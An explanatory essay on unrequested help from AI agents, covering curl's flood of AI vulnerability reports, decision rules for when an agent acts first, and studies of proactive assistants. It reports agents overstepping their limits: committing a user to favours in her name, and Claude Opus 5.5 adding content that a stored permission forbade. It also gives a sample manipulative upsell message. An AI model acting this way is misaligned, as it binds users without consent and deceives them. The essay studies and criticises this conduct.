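Maintainers more often complain about the time that unrequested work takes. curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, has an estimated 30 billion installations, and for years it paid people who reported security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated material, and only about 5% had identified a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, and some of them might have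 only three hours a week for curl. In an interview with RedMonk, *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, he called this "a little bit of abuse" because the senders had made no effort to check what the AI told them.

curl stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026. Other projects have changed their rules in different ways.

- **Bans.** RedMonk reported that Ghostty, a terminal program, permanently bans people who submit bad AI-generated code.
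- **Restrictions.** Godot (2026), which makes a game engine, bans autonomous agents and announced that it would also forbid AI-generated text in conversations between people, as "a basic principle of respect". Anyone with three or fewer accepted contributions will need permission before proposing a new feature.
- **Closure.** The drawing tool tldraw decided to close all outside pull requests automatically. Its founder asked in tldraw's *Stay away from my trash* why, if writing code is now the easy part, "would I want someone else to write it?" CodeNote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* lists the Ladybird web browser and the coding tool Codex among projects that also stopped taking outside contributions in 2026.

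GitHub, which hosts much of this work, let projects restrict pull requests to collaborators or turn them off, according to its *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026). It later let them cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that the number of pull requests merged each month has grown from about 25 million in January 2023 to more than 90 million now. Merged pull requests are changes that somebody accepted, so this growth in activity doesn't measure how many contributions were unwelcome.

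Godot's reasons for its rules involve reciprocity as well as time. Reviewing a stranger's code is tedious, but reviewers feel it is worthwhile because the newcomer learns from it and may one day review code for the project. Godot's maintainers find it much harder to justify spending their free time on reviews when the feedback goes to a machine. They object to giving help that nobody will pass on, and don't seem to worry about owing the contributor anything.

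### Reports that are too good to ignore

Some unrequested AI work has been very useful. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 possible faults, most found with an AI code analyser. About 50 led to fixes. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) called the technology "an excellent new project assistant". By October, however, Rogers and another researcher had together sent over 400 suspected faults. Aisle, a security company, has since found 35 vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or individual, and its staff have written several dozen changes to the code.

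The curl team's workload grew as the reports improved. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless submissions had stopped being a problem by spring. The share of reports that identified a real vulnerability had risen to 15 or 16%, but about twice as many were arriving as in 2025. By May, the team was getting more than one a day, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). At two reports a week, with 5% identifying a real vulnerability, the team would have learned of one about every ten weeks, compared with about one a week at one report a day and 15%. If each report still took between 1.5 and 12 hours, seven a week would need roughly 10 to 84 hours of mostly unpaid work.

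People who dislike AI have told the project to ignore these reports. In October 2026 Stenberg replied that it can't, because a real flaw endangers users however somebody found it. Ignoring one would be close to a betrayal of those users, and would also harm curl's reputation and its paying customers. None of this is a debt to the sender or the software, so the maintainers would have to do the work even if nobody owes a machine anything. Accurate reports are harder to refuse than bad ones, which the maintainers can just close.

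Maintainers have still found ways to limit unsolicited help. The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, and Stenberg (2026) wrote that the maintainers felt relief within days. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. Since October 26, people have had to submit less serious flaws in public so that others can share the work.

Volume can still be a problem when a project has asked for the help. In late October a curl maintainer signed the project up for a scanning service from Anthropic, which soon sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not faults at all. The suggested fix for the last one would have created the weakness the report described. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. Yet in September, before curl joined,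 an Anthropic employee using the same scanner had reported one of curl's worst flaws in years.

### Debts in the user's name

An agent can also accept favours for its user from people who give something up to help. The user may learn of the debt only afterwards, and other people will probably hold her to it if the agent signed her name. The email to Pike was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

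In an invented example, the woman's agent has booked the 6 a.m. flight, and at 9 p.m. it sends her arrival time to Priya, a friend who lives near her destination airport. Priya offers to pick her up at 7:30. The agent replies as the woman, "That's so kind, thank you! Let me buy you lunch on Friday." The woman would have been happy to take a taxi, and she had planned to go home on Thursday night.

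| When she finds out | What Priya has given up | What backing out requires |
|---|---|---|
| 9:05 p.m. | Nothing yet | A short message |
| 11 p.m. | She has postponed a morning call | An apology, and the call stays postponed |
| 7:30 a.m., at the airport | Her morning | Sending her away from the kerb |

Suppose the woman values the lift at $30 and Priya's lost morning at $80, and weights benefit and cost at 0.5 each. Her indebtedness under Greenberg's formula is then 55. If the agent had found her an equally good ride at no cost to anyone, her indebtedness would be 15. On Simmons's account, she has not accepted the favour while she knows nothing about it, but she accepts it if she willingly gets into the car.

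The two friends also have different ideas of what happened, because Priya believes that the woman thanked her and suggested lunch, and the woman did neither. The gap could be wider if the agent had asked for the lift instead of accepting an offer, since Priya would remember a request that the woman never made. Asking can add to a person's sense of obligation, so the woman, who hadn't asked, might feel that she owed less than Priya expected. No study seems to have tested this.

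She could explain that her agent wrote the message. That might get her out of lunch, but Priya would learn that software also wrote the thanks, which were part of the reason Priya gave up her morning. A good friend may find this funny, but Pike and Hickey, who were strangers to the sender, did not. The woman may decide not to risk telling her, and instead change her ticket home and buy Priya lunch on Friday.

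## When an agent should act first, and how it should hand over the work

An agent that accepts a lift from Priya is guessing that its user wants one. Any agent that acts first has to guess, and it will sometimes be wrong. It therefore needs a way to decide how sure it must be before acting, and it needs to hand over its work in a form that the user can easily ignore or undo.

### Horvitz's rule

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposed that an agent should act unprompted only if it expects this to do the user more good than doing nothing. Researchers on proactive AI still cite this rule. Horvitz applied it in LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. LookOut learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

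The rule compares four outcomes, because the user either wants the help or doesn't, and the agent either acts or doesn't. The rule is simpler if doing nothing has a value of zero. Let b be the benefit of acting when the user wants the help, h the harm of acting when they don't, and p the probability that they want it.

Expected value of acting = pb − (1 − p)h

Act if p > h / (b + h)

Suppose a plane ticket is worth 10 to the woman with the cancelled flight if she wants it, and leaves her 5 worse off if she doesn't. Her agent should buy it if the probability that she wants it is above a threshold of 5/15, or about 0.33. Horvitz points out that unwanted help does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. Failing to help matters more when someone is in a hurry, which lowers it.

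### A cost for felt obligation

Under Horvitz's rule, acting does harm only when the user doesn't want the help. But if help makes the user feel obligated, even welcome help does some harm. The term d, proposed here as an addition to his rule, represents that harm.

Expected value of acting = pb − (1 − p)h − d

Act if p > (h + d) / (b + h)

If d is 3, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.53. An agent that is 40% sure the woman wants the ticket should buy it under Horvitz's rule but not under the extended one. If d is greater than b, the threshold is above 1, so the agent should never act first, however sure it is.

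Nobody has measured d for an AI agent, and these numbers are only illustrations. If people feel they owe machines nothing, d is zero and Horvitz's rule needs no change. If they do feel indebted, Greenberg's formula suggests that d should be larger when the help is more useful, so using a single value of d is a simplification. For example, if d is 3 when the woman wants the ticket and 1 when she doesn't, the threshold is 6/13, or 0.46. Self-threat could add a similar harm, since people can feel threatened even by help they want.

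Default effects can also inflate p, if the agent counts every ticket its user keeps as one she wanted.

### When to ask first

LookOut could also ask users what they wanted. Let c be the cost of the question to the user. If people accept only the help they want, and feel no obligation for help they have agreed to, the expected value of asking is pb − c. Asking is then better than acting when:

c < (1 − p)h + d

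The right-hand side is the harm of an unwanted ticket and the felt obligation, both of which asking first avoids. The table uses the same figures as before (b = 10, h = 5, d = 3), and doing nothing scores zero.

| Probability that she wants the ticket | Buy it | Ask, if c = 1 | Ask, if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −3.5 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 8 | 5 |

If a question burdens her by only 1, asking is always better than buying, although silence is best when p is below 0.1. If the question puts pressure on her, so that c is 4, buying is best when p is above 0.8 and silence is best when p is below 0.4. A burden that large is possible, since Harari and Amir found that offering help was no less threatening than providing it.

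The case for asking depends heavily on d, the felt obligation. Without it, buying is better than asking once p is above 0.8, even when c is only 1. The case also assumes that people feel no obligation for help they have agreed to. That is doubtful, since the students in Greenberg and Saxe's study felt about as obligated for useful help that was offered as for useful help that was imposed. If the woman would feel the same obligation after saying yes, asking is better than buying only when c is below (1 − p)(h + d). Buying is then the best choice above p = 0.875 when c = 1, and asking is never the best choice when c = 4. A felt obligation is therefore a reason to ask first only if asking reduces it, and nobody has tested whether it does with an AI agent.

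### What a question costs

Researchers have begun to estimate c, at least in terms of attention. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues penalized agents one point for each question, up to one more if it was hard to read, and up to another if it was avoidable, for instance because the user had already answered it. Two annotators then compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of the judgments that weren't ties, they found the conversation with the higher penalty more tiring. Avoidable questions seemed to be the main reason, because question length predicted the annotators' choices little better than chance.

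The researchers also tested eight language models as customer-service agents, with software playing the customers. Limiting the agents to one to three questions per task reduced the demand on customers' attention by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of their score. That second figure understates what the limits took away, because the agents could earn much of the score without asking anything. They kept only 49–80% of the extra score that came from asking questions. Telling the agents to ask sparingly, without a set limit, reduced the demand on attention by only 16%.

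These figures measure effort, not whether a question makes it awkward to say no. "Shall I book it?" takes two seconds to read, but some people may find it hard to refuse.

Developers can also train agents to take such burdens into account. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 0.1 points off an agent's reward for each question that a simulated user had to think about and then couldn't answer, and 0.5 for each question that would have made the user do extra work. A version trained without these penalties asked more and more questions of both kinds. Thirty-three people with programming experience then tried the agent trained with the penalties and two others. These participants judged that it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of cases, though some still complained of excessive or generic ones.

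That training penalised bad questions, which is different from penalising unneeded help. *PASK* (2026) comes closer. Its objective subtracts a weighted penalty for unnecessary or badly timed help from the value of the help. The framework in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy as drawbacks. Neither formula has a separate term for felt obligation, so an agent that followed them would not account for the obligation a person might feel after a welcome favour.

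### Timing and frequency

A programming assistant can make people more productive and still annoy them. Chen and colleagues had 65 students code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three assistants that also made unrequested suggestions. All three assistants increased the share of tests the students' code passed, by 11.6% to 18%, but the students' preferences varied widely.

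| Assistant | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions, with a preview of the changes | 12.1% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

The third assistant waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20, and showed five at a time instead of three. Students called it "distracting" and "annoying", though a developer who looked only at the code would have seen nothing wrong with it. The assistant also lacked some of the instructions that guided the other versions, so frequency may not explain the whole difference.

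The right moment depends on what the person is doing. Horvitz measured how long people spent on an email before they turned to their calendar, and found that they took longer over longer messages. LookOut therefore waited longer to offer help when the message was longer. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten players objected to a game assistant that offered advice after every move. They rarely disliked the advice itself, and several found it useful when they asked for it. One complained that the assistant gave feedback on every change "even though you haven't finished your updates".

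A pause can also mislead an agent, because someone who has stopped typing may be stuck or thinking. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compared a programming tool that waited for prompts with two versions that also acted on their own. Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* that users in that study sometimes felt interrupted by suggestions triggered by inactivity, because they were still thinking.

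Kotalwar and colleagues tested a maths tutor with 117 adults who solved calculus problems on paper, most of them with a phone camera that let the tutor see their work. For 40 of them, the tutor checked the page at regular intervals and could speak first if it saw a clear error or the learner had been stuck on the same step for some time. It did not treat a pause alone as a sign of trouble, and it chose to wait after 96% of its 5,047 checks. It sent 167 unrequested messages to 32 people, and 157 of these corrected an error. On a seven-point scale, the recipients rated the messages 5.5 for supporting their progress and 2.5 for interrupting their work.

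Another tutoring experiment found that unrequested help reduced people's sense of control. In *Should AI Ask First?*, Otmani, Bodonhelyi and colleagues (2026) had 81 people watch a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities. Some had an AI mentor that waited for questions, while others had one that started conversations at natural breaks in the video unless the learner had talked to it recently.

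People whose mentor spoke first exchanged an average of 10.5 messages with it, compared with 2.9 in the other group. But they did not learn significantly more, and they reported having less choice and control. Judging the mentor by usage alone would therefore have overstated its benefit.

The calculus learners did not report a similar loss of control. Their tutor spoke up mainly when it found a mistake, while the video mentor spoke at the start of each new chapter, whether or not the learner needed help. This difference in timing might explain the result, but the tasks and questionnaires also differed. Neither experiment measured indebtedness.

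### Agents that do too much

An agent can follow a good rule and still act too often if it misjudges what its user wants or has allowed. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models on 400 invented everyday situations in which a person had a need but had not asked for help. Each model could search the person's emails, calendar and files, then do nothing, alert the person, prepare something, or act. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 of the responses.

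The annotators rejected 3,575 of the models' responses, and in 61% of those cases the model had acted too early or gone too far. Acting too early was almost three times as common as acting too late. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did nothing in 30% of cases, and the annotators accepted 73% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro did nothing in only 4% of cases, and they accepted 56% of its responses. Another model was never wrong to stay silent, but only because it almost never did, and they accepted 55% of its responses.

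When the timing was right, about half of the rejected reminders gave too little help, while three-quarters of the rejected actions went too far. In most cases where an action went too far, another model had produced an acceptable reminder or draft at the same point. So in the case of the cancelled flight, the agent should find out more before it speaks and commit the woman to less.

The annotators were judging help for fictional people, so the results didn't affect them. Some real users would want more initiative than the annotators allowed, and others would want less. Pei and colleagues also looked at each response separately, so they didn't account for how annoying a fifth reminder in one day would be.

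### Ways to hand over the work

An agent that isn't sure enough to buy a ticket can do something smaller. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. In the flight example, the agent could hold the seat. A hold might be worth slightly less to the woman than a purchase, because she still has to confirm it, but an unwanted hold would do much less harm and probably create less obligation. If b is 9 and h and d are both 1, the threshold falls from 0.53 to 0.2.

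The choices below are all meant to reduce h, d or both. There is no direct evidence that any of them makes people feel less indebted to an AI agent.

| Choice | Why it might help | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer standing permission | Requested help is less threatening | Tested for single requests, inferred for standing permission |
| Leave drafts unapplied | The person's own version remains the default | Default effects tested on other decisions, inferred for agents |
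| Let silence mean no | Nobody ends up with help because they missed a message | Default effects tested on other decisions, inferred for agents |
| Make discarding one step | Refusing takes less effort | Inferred, with mixed evidence on effort |
| Don't stress effort | People feel more indebted when a helper gives up more | Tested with imagined human helpers, inferred for AI |
| Never cite past help in a later request | People sometimes do more for a machine that has helped them | Effect of the help tested with mixed results, effect of citing it inferred |
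| Keep offers of paid services separate | The help doesn't become a favour that sells something | Inferred |

Standing permission turns unrequested help into help requested in advance. Several students in Chen and colleagues' experiment wanted something similar, such as an opt-in or a control for how often suggestions appeared. Standing permission works best with limits. "Rebook me if an airline cancels, for up to $300, and get me there by 9" gives the agent much more information than "handle my travel". *Proactive Service Agents* adds that developers should not treat a lack of permission as just another cost, because an agent would then act without permission whenever it expected a large enough benefit. On that principle, the agent may not spend money that the woman has not allowed it to spend, however large b is.

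Standing permission may not reduce indebtedness, however. If asking for help adds to a sense of obligation, a user who has set up a rule might feel more indebted for the ticket. But a rule set up months ago may feel like a setting rather than a request, so the question is open.

Leaving drafts unapplied and treating silence as a refusal both protect people who are busy, asleep or not paying attention. Chen and colleagues' programming assistant previewed its changes and didn't alter the student's code until the student accepted them. When a user didn't answer LookOut's question, it waited for a time that depended on how likely they were to want the help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. An agent with standing permission to act is an exception, because its user has already said yes.

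Refusing should take one step and require no explanation. LookOut accepted "no", "not now" and "go away", and users could also close the email. But Tao and colleagues' experiment suggests that an easy refusal doesn't make people look at what they are accepting. For an expensive or irreversible step, it may help to make accepting a little slower, for example by showing the price and refund terms before the button that confirms the purchase.

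An agent has good reasons to remember what it has done, but it shouldn't cite past help to get something from the user. It can tell the woman "You chose an aisle seat last time" because the reminder serves her, but it shouldn't say "I found you a seat last time, so could you rate these itineraries?" The same test applies to paid services. If upgrading her plan would help her, the agent's developer can say so on a page about plans, at a time when she isn't dealing with a cancelled flight. Keeping sales separate from help would also make the agent's advice easier to trust.

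### Two messages about the same flight

A poor message might read:

> Great news! Your flight was cancelled, but I spent all evening comparing 43 alternatives and bought you a lovely seat at 6 a.m. I know how much tomorrow's meeting means to you. I also got you that $300 refund last month, so why not upgrade to Premium and let me do even more? If you would rather travel another way, please contact the airline.

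A better one might read:

> Your flight tonight is cancelled. I am holding a seat on the 6 a.m. flight, which lands at 7:15 and costs $210. You have not paid anything. If you do nothing, you will lose the seat at midnight. The night train also arrives before your meeting and costs $95.

Under the better message are three buttons: "Book the flight", "Drop the hold" and "See other options".

The poor message claims that the search took an evening of effort, when the software finished it in a few seconds. It brings up an old favour to sell a subscription, and tells the woman to contact the airline if she wants to undo the purchase. It also leaves out the price and the fact that the ticket is non-refundable. Most of this would be bad practice even if nobody felt indebted to a machine, so the advice is safer to follow while the evidence is so thin.

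The better message also favors the flight. It mentions the flight before the train, and the hold makes the flight look like the sensible choice. But she can see the alternative and its price, and she knows what will happen if she ignores the message. Nobody has compared messages like these. A fair test would include some unsuitable flights, to see whether people could turn them down.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

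OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that sets out how their models should behave, called the Model Spec at OpenAI and a constitution at Anthropic. Both companies revise these documents from time to time. This section compares the Model Spec of December 2025 with the constitution of January 2026.

OpenAI relies more on agreed limits for unrequested action. It wants an agent to stay within a scope the user has accepted, which can include a spending limit and when to check in, and to prefer reversible actions with few side effects. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment of what the person would want. If a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out others it notices but need not fix them. Because stopping to ask can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are clear and reversible, and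 to be most willing to pause just before a destructive step.

Under both approaches, an agent would probably tell the woman about the cancellation and hold a seat, but it would not be justified in buying a non-refundable ticket based on a guess unless she had already given it permission to spend the money.

Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and a traveller may be happy never to deal with an airline again. OpenAI's rules focus more on emotional reliance and social isolation.

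Both companies forbid manipulation. OpenAI also tells its models not to pursue revenue or upselling for the company as a goal of their own. Anthropic allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant. An agent that mentioned an old refund to sell an upgrade would arguably break both sets of rules, although the rules address pressure in general rather than the obligations that favours create.

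Published rules don't guarantee good behaviour. In one situation that Pei and colleagues tested, the stored permission allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 found this restriction but still added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning. Across all the situations, annotators judged that Claude Opus 5.5 went too far in 8% of its responses and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 15%. Luna used only about a tenth as much reasoning per response, so this is not a fair comparison between the companies.

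### The cost of staying silent

So far, doing nothing has counted as zero, which often understates the harm it does. If the 6 a.m. flight has one seat left and the agent says nothing, the woman may miss her meeting. Suppose silence leaves her 5 worse off if she wanted help. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold for buying the ticket falls from 0.53 to 8/20, or 0.4. Asking is no better than silence if she is asleep and the seat will be gone by morning. An agent with standing permission could buy the ticket, while one without permission could only hold the seat or try to wake her.

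An agent that waits for a request also relies on people knowing when they need help and how to ask for it. Of the 117 people in the calculus experiment, 23 said that asking was work, and 20 wished that the tutor would step in unprompted. One participant said, "I wouldn't even know how I should phrase my question". Twelve of the 20 had used the version that could speak first, and 11 of those 12 wanted more unrequested help than they had already received. People wanted different kinds of help. One learner wanted the tutor to point out mistakes unprompted but leave the next step to them.

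An agent that waits to be asked may give less help to the people who need it most. In the video experiment, 31.8% of those whose mentor waited for questions never used it, compared with 8.1% of those whose mentor spoke first. *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, reports that one group of learners, who readily accepted help, was found only when the mentor took the initiative. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) warns that agents that wait for requests may favour students who already have strong digital skills and know how to manage their own learning.

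The evidence that these people gain more from unrequested help is still weak. In the calculus experiment, learners who started with low scores did about one point better, out of nine, with the tutor that could speak first than with the one that could see their work but waited. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Kotalwar and colleagues present it only as a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

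People may dislike asking for help for different reasons, and the reasons matter for d. Someone who hates to owe anything might prefer unrequested help, if it leaves her feeling less obligated. Someone who finds any social exchange awkward might also find it hard to say no, and would end up with help she didn't want. An agent can't easily tell these two people apart by watching what they accept.

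An agent could ask its users once, during setup, what it may do without checking and how much it may spend. People who dislike asking for help are unlikely to look for those settings themselves.
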